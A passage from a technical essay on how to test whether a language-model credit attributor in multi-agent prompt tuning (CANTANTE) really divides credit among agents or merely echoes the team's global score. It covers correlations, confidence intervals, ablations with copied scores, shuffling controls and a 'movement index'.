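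Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, found this gap in real data, though for a different kind of score. They tested whether a model's certainty, computed from the probabilities it assigns to its own words, predicts correct answers. For all five models and all four measures of certainty, it predicted which questions the model tends to get right better than it predicted which answers to a single question were right. For one model, GPT-OSS-20B, certainty was nearly useless for telling right from wrong answers to the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) introduces a measure that tests only this ability, by comparing only answers to the same question.

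In a more extreme case from machine translation, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, trained a program to guess the quality of a translation from the source sentence alone. In a ranking of automatic metrics for Chinese to English, it came fourth when they pooled all the sentences, ahead of several serious metrics, but joint last when they compared only translations of the same sentence. GEMBA-MQM, a metric built on GPT-4, rose from seventh to joint first under the same change.

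Pooling runs across queries can also hide an attributor that just copies the global score. For example, three queries might have three runs each, with every run passing on the first query, one on the second, and none on the third. An attributor that uses only the global scores, but compares each run with the others for the same query, gives 0 to every run of the first and third queries because their scores don't differ. On the second query, it gives +1 to the run that passes and -1 to the two that fail. The pooled correlation is 0.57, which looks acceptable, but the correlation within the second query, the only one where the scores vary, is 1.

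Correlating within queries avoids both errors. But when the score is pass or fail, the developer has to drop any query that gets the same result under every configuration, because its correlation is undefined. If each configuration solves 82% of equally hard queries, nine configurations will all pass on about 17% of them.

Less obviously, ties in the global score can hide copying. Suppose an attributor copies the score and adds a tiny random amount, too small to lift any failure above any pass. The credits then have no ties, but the scores are still only passes and failures, so the Spearman correlation cannot reach 1. With many runs and a pass rate of $p$, it is about $\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$. That is 0.87 when half the runs pass, 0.67 when 82% do, and 0.44 when 7% do, so an attributor that copies almost perfectly can get a modest correlation on a benchmark where the team nearly always fails. Coarse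 scales in general lower the rank correlation. *Asymptotic Properties of Spearman's Rank Correlation for Variables with Finite Support* reports a simulation in which two quantities with an ordinary correlation of 0.5 had a rank correlation of 0.42 after each was divided into five categories.

Averaging over queries removes most ties and, if every configuration runs the same queries, cancels out differences in query difficulty. But it also reduces noise, which makes weak copying of the global score look stronger. Suppose an attributor copies the global score and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. Suppose also that the queries are equally hard and that the configurations' true pass rates vary around one half with a standard deviation of 0.1. The Pearson correlation is 0.64 across individual runs and 0.82 after averaging over fifty queries, although the attributor has not changed.

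Readers need to know the level at which a correlation was calculated to interpret it. The within-query figure is closer to the definition of echoing, which concerns single runs. The configuration figure describes what a prompt optimiser receives. Zehle describes a correlation between the score of a joint configuration and the credits of its prompts, which suggests the configuration level. If the calculation also pools the steps of tuning, credits and scores may rise together over the steps even for an agent whose prompt makes no difference, because tuning improves all the agents' prompts at once. Correlating within each step and averaging the results would prevent this.

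### Putting an interval on the correlation

A textbook 95% interval for a correlation $r$ from $n$ pairs uses the Fisher transformation. Deutsch and colleagues give the version for Spearman correlations:

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{arctanh}(r) \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{1+r^2/2}}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

If an agent's credits have a correlation of 0.5 with the global score across nine configurations, the 95% confidence interval runs from -0.29 to 0.88, so one step of CANTANTE's tuning gives almost no evidence of how closely the two are related. With 90 configurations, the interval runs from 0.32 to 0.65.

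The formula assumes normally distributed data and independent pairs, and credits are unlikely to satisfy either condition. A bootstrap doesn't require normality. The developer randomly draws as many configurations as she started with, with replacement, and does the same for queries. She then recomputes the correlation from the credits and scores for every combination of a drawn configuration and a drawn query. She repeats this at least a thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the correlations as the interval.

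It matters that she resamples both. Deutsch and colleagues checked how often 95% confidence intervals contained the correlation measured on new summarisation systems and new texts. Across their three datasets, the intervals contained it 82% to 98% of the time when they resampled both systems and texts, but only 58% to 73% of the time when they resampled just the texts. The intervals from resampling both were wide. For ROUGE-2, a standard metric, the interval ran from -0.09 to 0.84 on a dataset with 16 systems and 100 texts.

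CANTANTE's prompts are not independent either, because its optimiser keeps a population of six prompts per agent and adds three new ones at each step, so many prompts reappear from step to step. The safest unit of analysis is therefore a whole tuning run, and Zehle has three per benchmark, one for each random seed. The published plots show the mean and standard deviation over these seeds. With only three values, a 95% interval for the mean extends about 2.5 standard deviations to either side, well beyond the whiskers in the plots.

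### What CANTANTE's correlations looked like

On MBPP, the programming benchmark, the validator's correlation was the highest and varied least across seeds, while the planner's and the coder's were much weaker. Zehle suggests that the validator is a particularly relevant target for tuning. The other two roles may work similarly well with many different prompts, or the validator's final judgement may limit how much their outputs can change the result.

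A simpler explanation is the validator's position in the workflow, which may partly explain the correlation but can't be the whole explanation. The validator returns the finished program once it finds nothing to fix, so the attributor sees the program that gets scored under the validator's name. The validator's credit would naturally follow that program's success, whether the attributor was reasoning well or badly. The last agents in the other two workflows also deliver the final answer, yet their correlations were moderate in one case and near zero in the other.

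On GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, the correlation between credit and global score was near zero for the first of the three executors, higher for the second and highest for the third. The correlation for the agent that merges their answers was in between. The pattern held with a different attribution prompt, a different attributor model and smaller sets of queries. Zehle's explanation is that the merging agent favours what it reads last, and reordering the executors could test this.

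The pattern was weak on HotpotQA, the question-answering benchmark. Correlations between credit and global score were near zero for the agent that checks for invented claims, on both sides of zero for the retriever, and moderately positive for the agents that extract facts and write the answer. Zehle offers two explanations that the correlations can't distinguish: the workflow has a bottleneck no single prompt can remove, or the attributor failed to find the real contributions.

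The near-zero correlations are the best evidence in these results that the attributor did not simply copy the global score. If it had given that score to every agent, the first executor would have had the same correlation as the third.

Two further experiments on GSM8K, each with a single seed, are harder tests of the measure. In one, Zehle gave the agents few-shot prompts with worked examples from the team's own early runs. Accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points, and the correlations for all four agents were between 0.32 and 0.65. Zehle reads this flatter pattern as a sign that the attributor was again copying the global score, and suggests that this may explain the lost accuracy. Elsewhere the paper gives another explanation, that examples from a weak team teach the agents that team's mistakes.

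These results don't establish that the credits echo the global score. The examples went into the agents' prompts, while the attributor's instructions stayed the same. If the examples led the three executors to solve problems in the same way, they would be right or wrong together, and accurate credits would rise and fall together too. The four correlations also don't differ by much. Their range, 0.32 to 0.65, matches the confidence interval for a single correlation of 0.5 from 90 configurations.

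In the other experiment, the attributor compared runs in groups of two instead of three. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 29.6%. The untuned prompts for the same seed had solved 69.4%, so tuning with these credits left the team far worse than no tuning. Yet the correlations barely changed, and the first executor's stayed near zero. Zehle attributes this to the credits keeping their average direction but becoming much noisier from query to query.

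That explanation may be right, but it is incomplete. Noise large enough to mislead the optimiser should also have weakened the correlations between credits and scores, unless they were already too low to fall much further. Either way, a developer who monitored only the correlations would have had no warning of the worst failure in the paper.

### What a perfect attributor would show

To read 0.5 as a sign of copying, one needs to know what accurate credits would give. Zehle doesn't work this out. A simple model, which is not from the paper, gives an answer. Suppose the global score is a sum of independent effects, one per agent, plus luck:

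$$G = x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n + \varepsilon$$

A perfect attributor gives agent $a$ the credit $x_a$. The other agents' effects and the luck are independent of $x_a$, so the covariance of $x_a$ with $G$ is just the variance of $x_a$. Writing $\sigma_a$ for the standard deviation of agent $a$'s effect and $\sigma_G$ for that of the score,

$$\mathrm{Corr}(x_a, G) = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_G} = \frac{\sigma_a}{\sigma_G}$$

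With four equal agents and no luck, $\sigma_G$ is twice $\sigma_a$, so perfect credits would have a correlation of 0.5 with the global score for every agent (about 0.48 for Spearman if the effects are normally distributed). An identity attributor gets 1 for each agent. Uniform correlations near 0.5 are what perfect credits would produce in a balanced team of four, so the few-shot results do not prove echoing.

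Some positive correlation between an agent's credit and the global score is unavoidable, because the agent's effect is part of that score. The same problem occurs in exams. According to *A novel alternative to analyzing multiple choice questions via discrimination index* (2019), a question often appears better at separating strong students from weak ones when the total includes its own marks.

The model also gives a rough check on the whole team. Without luck, a perfect attributor's squared correlations with the global score add up to 1, however unequal the agents are. For example, if one agent's effect varies three times as much as each of the other three, the correlations are 0.87, 0.29, 0.29 and 0.29, and their squares still add up to 1. Luck lowers the total. A pure echo in a team of four gives a total of 4. In the few-shot experiment, the four correlations range from 0.32 to 0.65, so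 their squares add up to between 0.73 and 1.37, which is much closer to the 1 of perfect credits than to the 4 of a pure echo.

An attributor that adds a lot of noise to the global score can produce correlations in the same range. If it gives every agent the global score plus independent noise with three times the score's variance, each correlation is again 0.5, so the correlations alone cannot be used to distinguish this attributor from a perfect one.

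When an agent's credits are accurate, their correlation with the global score measures how much of the score's variation comes from that agent, which is different from how necessary the agent is. A coder is indispensable, but if all nine coder prompts work equally well, its effect doesn't vary and its correlation is near zero. Even perfect credits correlate less with the score in a larger team. In the additive model, one of nine equal agents accounts for a ninth of the score's variance, so its correlation is 0.33.

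A real team's result is rarely a simple sum of its agents' contributions. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) prove in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* that once agents interact, an agent's contribution has to depend on which others are present. But the conclusion about 0.5 does not depend on contributions being additive. For example, a team might have three executors that are each independently right 70% of the time, and a merging agent that goes with the majority. If an attributor gives +1 to an executor that was right and -1 to one that was wrong, each executor's credits have a correlation of 0.47 with the team's result.

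### Six runs with the right correlations and the wrong credits

Accurate credits can look like a noisy copy of the global score. A varied pattern of credits also doesn't show that the attributor read the trace. In the table below, three runs pass and three fail. An agent gets -1 if it was at fault and +1 otherwise.

| Run | Global score | Agent really at fault | Wrong attributor blames |
|---|---|---|---|
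| 1 | 1 | none | planner |
| 2 | 1 | none | none |
| 3 | 1 | planner | none |
| 4 | 0 | planner | validator |
| 5 | 0 | coder | planner |
| 6 | 0 | validator | coder |

In run 3 the planner made a mistake and another agent repaired it. With the correct credits, the planner gets -1 in one passing run and one failing run, so its correlation with the score is 0. The coder and the validator each get -1 in a single failing run, so each has a correlation of 0.45.

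The wrong attributor assigns the wrong credits in all four runs that contain a fault, and it marks the planner as at fault in run 1, where nothing went wrong. Its correlations are 0, 0.45 and 0.45, the same as before. Credits that copied the global score would give correlations of 1, 1 and 1, so the test does rule out copying.

Many other wrong answers give the same correlations. The planner's correlation stays at 0 as long as it takes the blame in one passing run and one failing run, and there are nine ways to choose them. The coder's and validator's correlations stay the same as long as each takes the blame in one failing run, with three ways to choose each run. That makes 81 sets of blame with identical correlations, of which one is correct. In general, a correlation depends only on the pairs of an agent's credit and the run's score. Swapping an agent's credits between two runs with the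 same score therefore doesn't change the correlation, although it may move the blame from a guilty agent to an innocent one.

Different correlations for different agents also don't rule out echoing in the sense defined earlier. An attributor could ignore the trace, give the validator the global score, and give the planner and the coder random numbers. Apart from chance variation, the correlation would be 1 for the validator and 0 for the other two. That resembles the MBPP result, with one strong correlation and two weak ones, yet the credits would contain nothing about what any agent did. The test can therefore detect a pure echo, but it can't show that the credits carry information beyond the score.

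### Three cheap companions

Three other statistics narrow the possibilities. Two need only the credits and scores the developer already has. The third needs a second round of calls to the attributor, but no new workflow runs.

The simplest measure is the correlation between agents' credits. If the attributor gives every agent the same overall judgment of the run, the planner's credits will follow the coder's as closely as they follow the score. The correlation for every pair of agents is 1 with an identity attributor and 0 with accurate credits in the additive model. However, accurate credits can also be highly correlated when agents' errors are linked. For example, a misleading plan can lead to bad code and an approval of that code, so all three agents deserve low credit. Comparing only runs with equal scores is more informative. In the additive model without luck, accurate credits for four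 equal agents then have a correlation of -0.33, because the total is fixed and a larger share for one agent leaves less for the others.

The spread of credits among runs with equal scores tests copying more directly. The developer takes runs of one query that all passed, or all failed, and computes the standard deviation of each agent's credit across them. The result is 0 for an identity attributor and for an echo with role weights. Zehle argues that when a whole group has the same score, the attributor can still tell the configurations apart by reading the agents' outputs. This statistic would test that claim, but the paper doesn't report it. The developer should compute it separately for passes and failures, because an attributor that gives every agent 1.0 on success would show a spread on failures and none on passes.

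The spread in an agent's credits at equal scores can be pure noise, so the developer also needs to know whether it recurs when she repeats the attribution. She first subtracts each agent's average credit at each score, because the part of the credit that follows the score will repeat perfectly even if the credits only copy the score. She then correlates the remainders from the first and second attributions. A correlation of 0.6 means that about 60% of the variance at equal scores is stable and the rest is noise.

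The second reading should put the runs into new groups or list them in another order. Zehle ran the attributor at a temperature of 0.1, at which a model gives nearly the same reply to the same input each time, so high agreement between exact repeats would show little. Agreement between repeats also helps in judging other comparisons. Chen and colleagues, who compute credits by rerunning the workflow, compare their rank correlation of 0.69 with a reference to the 0.73 between two such references.

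The next table shows all four statistics for a team of four equal agents whose effects add up, with no luck involved. The noisy echo described above has three times as much noise as score. The last attributor works out each agent's credit correctly from the trace but assigns it to the next agent.

| Attributor | Credit and score | Between agents | Share of credit variance left at equal scores | Agreement of repeats at equal scores |
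|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 | 1 | 0% | undefined |
| Noisy echo | 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% | 0 |
| Perfect | 0.5 | 0 | 75% | 1 |
| Perfect, wrong names | 0.5 | 0 | 75% | 1 |

Repeating the attribution distinguishes the noisy echo from the perfect attributor, which the correlation with the score could not do. The last two rows are identical, and more data would not change that. To distinguish those two cases, the developer has to know from another source which agent was at fault.

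## Replacing the attributor with a copy of the global score

A developer can test whether the credits are useful without knowing which agent was at fault, by tuning the workflow twice. In one run the attributor supplies the credits, and in the other the identity attributor gives every agent the global score. The agents, queries, starting prompts and optimiser stay the same, so any difference between the two tuned teams should come from the credits. This is an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system.

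In CANTANTE, a candidate prompt normally reaches the optimiser with its average credit. In the ablation it arrives with the average score of its configuration,

$$r_{a,i} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} G_{q,i}$$

The agent $a$ does not appear on the right-hand side, so all the prompts in a configuration get the same score.

The copied scores should be on the same scale as the credits. A pass/fail score runs from 0 to 1 and a credit from -1 to +1, so doubling the score and subtracting 1 puts it on the credit scale. This matters because CAPO, the default optimiser, can penalise long prompts, and a penalty of fixed size would have twice the relative effect on unscaled scores, whose range is half as wide. Zehle describes passing the score directly to the optimiser.

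### Equal steps and equal tokens

Copying the global score uses no tokens, whereas the attributor uses tokens on every query. The developer therefore has to decide whether to stop the two tuning runs after the same number of optimisation steps or the same number of tokens. With equal steps, the comparison shows whether the optimiser learns more per step from credits than from copied scores. With equal tokens, it shows whether the attributor is worth the tokens it uses, because the run with copied scores can use the saved tokens for extra steps.

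Zehle made both comparisons on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, with one random seed (42).

| Credits | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untuned prompts) | 69.4% |
| Attributor | 84.0% |
| Copied score, equal steps | 70.6% |
| Copied score, equal tokens | 79.6% |

After the same number of steps, the copy barely improved on the untuned prompts and finished 13.4 percentage points behind the attributor. With the same number of tokens, the gap was 4.4 points, which is the more relevant figure for a developer with a fixed budget. Even that comparison may slightly favour the attributor, because its tokens come from a 120-billion-parameter model and may cost more than the agents' tokens.

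The copy's 9-point rise between the two stopping points is surprisingly large. Attribution and prompt rewriting together used about 26% of the tokens on this benchmark, and the copy still uses tokens for rewriting. If other token use per step were the same, skipping attribution would allow at most a third more steps. Either the copy was still improving quickly when the equal-steps comparison stopped, or its accuracy varies widely from step to step. In both cases, the 13.4 points depend heavily on where Zehle stopped the comparison.

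### How much one seed can show

CANTANTE's accuracy on GSM8K averaged 82.3% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 4.35 points, almost equal to the equal-token gap of 4.4 points. The published mean and standard deviation imply accuracies of about 85.6% and 77.4% on the two seeds other than 42, and the lower of these is below the copy's accuracy on seed 42. If the two methods were equally good and their results varied independently by this much, the attributor would lead by at least 4.4 points in about 24% of single-seed comparisons, but by at least 13.4 points in only about 1.5%. The 13.4-point gap at equal steps is therefore better evidence that the attributor helps.

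The other single-seed experiments suggest a similar level of noise. Cutting the tuning queries from 300 to 150 lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, but cutting them to 75 lowered it by only 2.8. Replacing CAPO with another optimiser raised accuracy by 3.2 points.

A standard formula gives the number of seeds needed for each method. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the 5% significance level, when results vary with standard deviation $\sigma$, the developer needs about

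$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.85 \times 4.35^2}{4.4^2} \approx 15.3$$

That means 16 seeds for each method, or 32 tuning runs. Zehle's 27 main tuning runs took about 100 GPU-hours, so 32 would take roughly 120. All the paper's experiments together took 130. A true gap of 13.4 points would need only about three seeds per method.

The figure of 16 is rough, because three seeds are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. The 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 2.3 to 27 points. The copy's results may also vary more than the attributor's. MIPROv2, one of the established optimisers in Zehle's comparison, had a standard deviation of 7.1 points, and if the copy's were that large, the developer would need 29 seeds per method. But she may need fewer runs if she uses the same seeds for both methods, since the seed fixes the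 starting prompts and the test questions. If the two methods' results had a correlation of 0.5 across seeds, eight pairs would be enough.

Zehle also concludes that a strong local optimiser already achieves a lot without an attributor, because the copy's 79.6% is about 9.8 points above MIPROv2's 69.8%. But the copy's score comes from seed 42 alone, while MIPROv2's is a mean over three seeds. Seed 42 was favourable, with untuned prompts solving 69.4% of the test problems compared with a three-seed average of 59.2%, so the fair comparison is with MIPROv2 on that seed.

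There is no identity ablation on MBPP or HotpotQA. MBPP would be especially informative, because CANTANTE's lead over the other optimisers was largest there.

### Why a copied score still teaches something

A good planner prompt raises the team's score on average, whoever its teammates are. If the method teams prompts up at random, the better of two planner prompts will therefore tend to have the higher score. But each prompt's score also depends on which teammates it happened to get. Suppose that four agents contribute equally, their effects are normally distributed and simply add up, and there is no other randomness. The better of two prompts for an agent then gets the higher copied score 67% of the time, whereas with correct credits it would always score higher. In a team of nine, the copied score's success rate falls to 61%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

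Running more queries within a step doesn't help, because each prompt keeps the same teammates throughout the step. Running more steps helps if the surviving prompts get new teammates, which may be why the copy of the global score gained so much from its extra steps.

Ben-Gal and Tong prove a corresponding result for training a model's weights by reinforcement learning. Agent $i$'s update is its signal multiplied by a vector $\Psi_i$, which points in the direction that makes the output it has just written more likely. With the shared reward $G$ as the signal, the average update points in the direction that improves the team. Now subtract a baseline $B_i$, such as an estimate of what the teammates would have scored alone. The average update becomes

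$$\mathbb{E}[\Psi_i (G - B_i)] = \mathbb{E}[\Psi_i G] - \mathbb{E}[\Psi_i B_i]$$

The vector $\Psi_i$ averages to zero over the outputs the agent might have written. If the baseline doesn't depend on which output the agent wrote, the last term is zero, and the average update is the same as with the shared reward. Such credits can therefore help only by making the updates less noisy.

Ben-Gal and Tong divide the remaining noise into three parts. The first is a floor that no choice of baseline can lower, and the second grows with the distance between the baseline and the best possible one. The third comes from random error in the estimated credit. It can add more noise than the baseline removes, so credits that are correct on average can still be worse to learn from than a copy of the global score. In one of their experiments, three agents each answered a mathematics problem and a router chose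 one answer to submit. Early in training, exact removal credits produced 0.26 times the noise of the shared reward. An estimate of those credits, correct on average, produced 1.9 times the noise early in training and 15.4 times later. The estimate involved dividing by the router's probability of choosing an answer, which became tiny as its choices became more predictable.

A language-model attributor also lacks the guarantee about direction, because it reads the agent's output before scoring it. If it gives long plans higher scores, it will push the planner towards long plans whether or not they help the team. Ben-Gal and Tong analyse a simpler signal with a similar bias, called winner-take-all, which rewards only the agent whose answer the router chose. Suppose two agents both have the right answer and the router picks the first agent's answer 80% of the time. Removing the first agent would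 not change the result, yet that agent receives an average reward of 0.8. In eight small simulated systems, agents trained this way always ended up performing worse than agents trained on the shared reward.

### Experiments with trained agents

Ben-Gal and Tong also trained real models with these signals, having committed to their predictions in advance. With three agents and seven seeds, the shared reward raised accuracy by 4.6 points on average, a less noisy contribution signal by 3.3, and the noisy removal estimate by 3.4. The differences between these gains were well within the uncertainty, and all four of their predictions about training failed.

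They expected credits to matter more in larger teams and tested this with nine agents. Each was a copy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, that answered GSM8K problems alone. A router picked one of the nine answers at random, and only that answer earned a reward. Each team included two sets of three identical copies. Within each set, one copy learned from the shared reward, one from winner-take-all and one from a removal estimate. All three received the same problems and team results, which removed much of the luck that comparing separate teams would have added.

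The copy trained on the removal estimate beat the copy trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons (p = 0.000075). Much of the advantage came from staying stable at higher learning rates. At twice the learning rate of the three-agent experiment, four of ten shared-reward copies ended more than 5 points below the untrained model, while none of the removal copies did. With each signal at its own best learning rate, the removal estimate led by 5.5 points (95% interval 0.1 to 20).

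This is good evidence that agent-specific signals can beat a copied score, but the setting suited them unusually well. A given agent determined the reward only one time in nine, so the shared reward usually depended on another agent's answer. In a workflow of a planner, a coder and a validator, every agent can affect every run. The agents in the experiment also never read each other's work, and the credits came from a formula, with no language model judging the answers. The removal estimate did not clearly beat winner-take-all either, leading in 21 of 30 comparisons (p = 0.071).

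Li and colleagues tested CCPO, their counterfactual method, on pairs of agents that do interact. One model, the thinker, writes out its reasoning, and another, the solver, reads it and answers. The thinker's credit is the team's score minus the score the solver gets without the reasoning. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, training with these credits beat training with the shared reward for all four base models, but only by 1.0 to 2.2 points. Results on other tests were mixed. On AMC23, where each question is worth 2.5 points, the credits raised one model's accuracy from 20% to 35% and lowered another's from 57.5% to 45%. Under a different training algorithm, one model lost 2.6 points on MATH500. Each figure comes from a single run, and the credits required extra computation that the shared-reward runs did not get.

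Li and colleagues also tried having language models assign credit. In their SEPO method, the thinker and the solver rate themselves and each other, and the ratings adjust a shared reward of +1 or -1 by at most 0.2. Compared with using the shared reward alone, adding the ratings changed MATH500 accuracy by 1.4, 0 and 0.2 points in three experiments. Because the adjustment was so small, each agent's reward remained close to a copy of the team's result. A larger adjustment might have changed accuracy more, in either direction.

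### Other reasons an attributor might win

If a developer repeats the GSM8K ablation with enough seeds and the attributor still gives better results than the global score, she can conclude that its credits are more useful to the optimiser, but not that it divides credit correctly. The attributor is a capable model that reads the agents' work, so it may do better only because it judges the whole run more accurately than a pass/fail test does.

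For example, suppose one configuration has a true pass rate of 60% and another 50%. After ten queries each, the better one will have the higher observed pass rate about 67% of the time, counting ties as half. If a model instead rated the quality of each run, with the same average difference of 0.1 and a random error of 0.3 per run, the better configuration would have the higher average rating about 77% of the time. The optimiser would learn faster from these ratings even if every agent in a run received the same one. The advantage would be largest when all the runs in a group pass or all fail, because the copied scores are then identical.

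Zehle concludes that comparing runs within a group is the central mechanism behind the gains. But switching to the identity attributor removes the language model as well as the comparison. Isolating the effect of comparison would require running the same attributor on one run at a time. Comparing runs is also not sufficient, since comparing them in pairs gives 29.6%, far below the 70.6% from copying the global score.

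A tie with the copy would also be ambiguous. The credits might be correct on average but too noisy to help, as with the removal estimate. The workflow might have a bottleneck that no prompt can fix. Or one agent might account for nearly all the variation in the score, so that the global score is already a good credit for that agent and the other agents hardly matter.

### Shuffled credits and a single quality score

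Further controls can distinguish between these explanations. In each, the developer changes what the optimiser receives and tunes the workflow again with the same seeds.

| Control | What each agent receives | What a tie with the real credits would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle within a run | the credit of a randomly chosen agent in the same run | dividing credit among the agents did not help |
| Shuffle among equal scores | its own credit from another run with the same score | what the credits add to the global score did not help |
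| Single quality score | one rating of the whole run, the same for every agent | the model's general judgement can explain the gain |
| Random credits | a random number | the gain did not depend on the credits |

Shuffling credits among the agents in a run keeps the run's average credit but removes the information about which agent received which credit. Roles may have different typical credits, however. If the coder usually gets 0.8 and the planner 0.3, shuffling adds large random swings that the real credits did not have, and the shuffled version could perform worse for that reason alone. To avoid this, the developer can subtract each role's average credit before shuffling and add that role's average back afterward. A simpler version gives every agent the mean of the run's credits, which adds no random swings.

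She needs to draw a new order for every run, because a fixed order, such as always giving the planner's credit to the coder and the coder's to the validator, would recreate the attributor that puts the right credits under the wrong names. In the additive model, that attributor does worse than copying, because each agent's prompts are scored on another agent's work and the optimiser picks the better of two prompts only half the time. The earlier statistics could not detect a real attributor that confuses the names, but it should lose to the identity attributor in a tuning run.

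Shuffling credits among runs with equal scores most closely matches the definition of echoing. Each agent keeps the same set of credits for passing runs and the same set for failing runs, but the credits no longer correspond to what the agent did. If only one configuration fails on a query, there is no other failure to swap with, so it keeps its real credits. With nine configurations that each solve 82% of equally hard queries, this happens on about a third of the queries. The developer can swap those credits with credits from failures on other queries.

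*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a shuffling test, though for the steps of a single agent. It trains a small model on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The method mixes credit for the whole attempt with credit for each step, and adjusts the mix according to how critical each step seems. The trained model succeeded on 96.9% of tasks. Shuffling the criticality scores among the steps lowered success to 88.5%, which was worse than the 93.1% achieved with a fixed, equal mix and no criticality scores.

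To get the single quality score, the developer should use the same model, the same groups of runs and nearly the same instructions, but ask for one number per run. If the quality score does as well as the real credits and both beat the copied score, the model's general judgement of each run is enough to explain the gain, and she can use the simpler quality score. If the quality score only matches the copied score and the real credits beat both, the gain comes from distinguishing between the agents. If the real credits beat the quality score and the quality score beats the copied score, both the general judgement and the distinction between agents help.

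Tuning with random credits shows how much the prompts improve without useful feedback. They can still improve, because the optimiser's language model may write better prompts on its own, and Zehle's procedure selects the final configuration by its score on the tuning queries. On seed 42, tuning with the copied score gained only 1.2 points over the untuned prompts at equal steps, and random credits might have gained as much. A run with random credits might also explain the 29.6% from comparing runs in pairs. If it also fell to about that level, uninformative credits would be enough to explain the drop. If it stayed near 70%, the credits from pairs must have steered the optimiser towards worse prompts.

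## Changing the score the attributor is shown

Comparing tuned teams takes many full tuning runs. Correlations take less computation, but they can't distinguish accurate credits from noisy copies of the global score. An experiment on the attributor's prompt can, and it needs no new runs of the workflow. The developer keeps the traces the same, changes only the global score in the prompt, and asks for the credits again. If the planner's credit changes by more than it does between repeated readings of the same prompt, the new score caused the change, since the planner's work is the same.

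She can prepare several versions of the prompt. One gives the true score, and another gives no score, to show how the attributor assigns credit from the traces alone. A third flips the scores, so passes are shown as failures and vice versa. If the attributor reads several runs together, as Zehle's does, another version gives them all the same score to test whether the credits still differ between runs. A last version hides the score and sets an unrelated field, such as a machine number, to 0 or 1. If the credits change with the machine number, any number in the prompt may be enough to change them.

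With groups of three runs, she should change one run's score at a time and leave the other two scores at their true values. If she flipped all three, she would change the scores of both the run being evaluated and the runs it is compared with, and she could not tell which change moved the credits.

### The movement index

Write $\bar c_a(1)$ for agent $a$'s mean credit when the prompt gives a score of 1, and $\bar c_a(0)$ for its mean credit on the same traces when the prompt gives 0. The movement index is

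$$M_a = \frac{\bar c_a(1) - \bar c_a(0)}{\text{width of the credit scale}}$$

A scale from -1 to +1 has a width of 2. If an attributor gives every agent +1 for a pass and -1 for a failure, each agent's index is 1, and if its ratings don't depend on the score it is shown, each index is 0.

Suppose a developer picks fifty runs in which the plan was clearly sound but the code was hard to check by reading it. Two attributors each read every run twice, once with each score.

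| Agent | First attributor, score 0 | Score 1 | Index | Second attributor, score 0 | Score 1 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | -0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Coder | -0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | -0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Validator | -0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | -0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Both attributors have an average index of 0.4, so the average does not distinguish them. The first mostly changes the score of the coder, whose work could explain either result. The second changes all three agents' scores equally, including that of the planner, whose plan was sound whatever the tests found. When scores change equally even for agents whose work could not explain the different result, it is a warning sign that the attributor is copying the overall result.

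Fifty runs are enough to see this. If the change in an agent's credit has a standard deviation of 0.5 across runs, the 95% interval for the index is about ±0.07. Having the attributor score the same few runs many times would give less assurance, because it might react unusually to those traces.

A low index doesn't rule out copying. The identity attributor gets only 0.5 if it passes on raw scores of 0 and 1, and the echo with role weights gets 0.3 for the planner, 0.8 for the coder and 0.2 for the validator. An attributor that works out the result for itself and copies that can even get an index of 0. The developer also needs to check that credits change with the trace when the score stays the same.

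### How much movement is justified

A failed hidden test is evidence against the coder, and a good attributor should use it. Suppose that after reading some code, the attributor estimates a 30% chance of a bug. Buggy code fails the tests 90% of the time, and correct code fails 10% of the time for other reasons. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a bug rises to 79% after a failure and falls to 5% after a pass. If credit runs from +1 for code that is certainly correct to -1 for code that is certainly buggy, the coder's credit should be about -0.59 after a failure and 0.91 after a pass. The index is then 0.75, even though the attributor did not copy the overall result.

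If the attributor had traced the code line by line and put the chance of a bug at 2%, the same calculation would give an index of 0.15. A high index for the coder can therefore mean that the attributor reads code badly and has to rely on the tests.

Sometimes an agent's credit should move in the opposite direction from the score. In Zehle's mathematics workflow, two executors might answer 12 and the third 15, and the merging agent might submit 12. If the prompt gives a failing score, 12 is wrong and 15 may be right, so the third executor's credit should rise. An attributor that copies the score would lower it along with the other agents' credit. Runs in which the agents disagreed are therefore especially useful for this test.

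The developer can also add an agent that cannot affect the result, such as one that writes a changelog after the code has gone to the tests. Its index should be 0, and any clear movement away from 0 means the attributor is copying the score it was shown.

Using the result also changes what the credit measures. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) notes that a score for one step of an agent's work does not cleanly separate that step's contribution from what followed if the score draws on later steps. If the developer wants to know whether the plan was sensible given what the planner knew, marking the plan down for a failure caused by bad luck is a mistake, which decision researchers call outcome bias (*Lessons from Luck*, 2026).

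A false score can also contradict the trace, which makes the attributor's response harder to interpret. In Zehle's programming workflow, for example, the validator can run one of the tests. If that test passed, either global score is believable. If it failed, a score of 1 is not believable, and the developer should leave that run out. A 120-billion-parameter attributor can often solve school mathematics problems itself, so a score of 0 for a correct answer will look strange. Zehle's prompt supplies an explanation for that case, since its worked example attributes the failure to the formatter when "x = 4" scores 0. An attributor that follows this example may reasonably assign most of the change in scores to whichever agent wrote the final answer.

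### Judges given an earlier score

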